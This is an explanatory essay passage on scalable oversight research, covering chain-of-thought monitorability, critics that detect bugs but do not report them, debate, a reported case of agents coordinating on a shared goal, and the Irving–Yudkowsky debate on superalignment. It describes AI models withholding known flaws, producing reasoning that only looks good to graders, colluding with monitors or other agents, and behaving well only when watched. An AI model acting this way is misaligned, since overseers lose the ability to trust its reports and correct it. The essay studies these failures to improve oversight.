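Rewards can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as one cause, so a reward like those in Wen and colleagues' experiment might leave developers without a reliable view of the model's reasoning, as well as without reliable ratings. Other suspected causes in the paper include penalties based on what a monitor finds in the reasoning, and graders that see the reasoning by accident. In both cases, training rewards reasoning that looks good to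 the grader, whether or not it is a true record of how the model reached its answer.

This creates a conflict with training for legibility. A developer who rewards a model for clear, convincing reasoning may get solutions that people can check but lose the evidence of how the model reached them. Kirchner and colleagues' proposal to separate the solver from the explainer would reduce the conflict. The reviewer could use the explanation to check the answer, and look for bad intentions in the solver's reasoning, which would not have been trained to be clear or convincing.

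Monitoring can fail even when the model's working is faithful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain of five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to succeed, and proposes an indicator for each so that developers can see which one failed first. One is that the monitor catches the harm. A weak monitor can miss a plain statement of intent, and a capable one might cooperate with the model it is supposed to watch.

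### Flaws that a critic detects but does not report

The discriminator-critique gap that Saunders and colleagues measured can't show why a model's critiques leave out flaws it has detected. Suppose a model gives high flaw scores to 40 of 50 faulty programs, but its critiques point out the bug in only 25. The model may be unable to name the other 15 bugs because it based those scores on a vague pattern, such as a style of code that often contains mistakes. Or it may be able to name all 15 and leave them out.

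A model can be unwilling to report flaws without having a plan. If raters mark down critiques that annoy them or take a long time to check, training will teach the critic to leave out some true objections. A model that reviews its own answers has a more direct incentive to stay silent if the same reward covers both jobs, because every flaw it reports lowers the mark for its answer. A model with goals of its own might also avoid reporting flaws that it wanted to leave in a program.

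Researchers can try to tell these explanations apart by changing the critic's incentive. Suppose they briefly train it with rewards for confirmed objections, and it then names 12 of the 15 missing bugs. It could probably have described those 12 all along, though it might have learned something new from the training. If nothing changes, the model may lack the ability, or the training may have failed to bring it out. A gap of zero can also be misleading, because a model that left the 15 bugs out of its critiques and also gave those programs low flaw scores would appear to detect 25 and explain 25. If researchers plant the bugs themselves, they can see which ones the critic left out without relying on its scores.

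The usual proposal is to train a separate critic and reward it for exposing flaws that a person can confirm. The model that wrote the program is rewarded when the reviewer approves it, but the critic is rewarded when the reviewer finds something wrong, so it loses reward by staying silent about a bug. Debate relies on the same opposition. The writer and critic can be copies of one model, as long as each role has its own reward. A penalty for false objections keeps the critic from inventing bugs to earn more reward.

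This works only if each model acts on its own reward. METR found that some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident took part in experiments that risked making them fail their own task, in order to gather information for the group. Nobody had trained them to work together in this way, but they shared the goal of getting a passing score on tasks that many had found impossible, and nobody had rewarded any of them for exposing the others. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how a trained critic would behave. It does show that developers can't assume that separate agents will act independently. They would have to test whether a critic reports flaws planted in the work of the particular model it oversees.

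### Irving and Yudkowsky on stronger systems

If models become far more capable than people, developers will have fewer ways to notice any of these failures. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, discussed scalable oversight for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), they began by looking for their largest disagreements. Yudkowsky suspected that one was over "superalignment", the task of aligning systems much more capable than people, which he expects to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving, now chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

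In *The Problem*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI progress will not stop at human ability and may pass it quickly. Within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best. If general ability rose this fast, developers who planned to retest their oversight at each small step would have time for very few tests. The best reply from Irving's side is that the judge in a debate doesn't need to keep up, because the two debaters are equally capable, and as one gets better at deceiving, the other gets better at exposing it. Khan and colleagues' results support this for debates in which the debaters can quote from a text, but in Engels and colleagues' games, extra ability did not always favour the overseer.

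Bensinger and colleagues think a superintelligent system would very likely pursue goals, and that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones. Even perfect ratings would not correct such a system if it behaved well whenever it expected people to grade it. Oversight does not have to solve this problem alone. Irving told Reed, an interviewer for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the leading laboratories' plans all combine some training of the model's character, some version of scalable oversight, and a lot of monitoring. Several imperfect layers can be safe together if they fail in different cases. A sceptic can answer that this is unlikely, because each layer relies on AI models with similar errors and perhaps similar goals.

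The sceptic can also question whether the honest side has an argument the judge can recognise as sound. On very hard questions, the truth may rest on a long chain of reasoning that a judge can't tell from an obfuscated argument. Prover-estimator debate fails safely by rejecting both. But if it rejects most answers to the questions people care about, competing developers will be tempted to use a less cautious method. That temptation is a problem with institutions more than with the mathematics.

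The two are closer on policy than this suggests. Bensinger and colleagues want a policy response aggressive enough to prevent catastrophe. When 80,000 Hours asked Irving when AI development should slow down, he answered "Now", though he thought it would be hard for one developer to slow down alone. He guessed that an agreement among fewer than ten people would be enough. A slowdown would give researchers time to make oversight work if Irving is right about alignment, but if Yudkowsky is right, it would have to last until there were better institutions or a very different understanding of AI.
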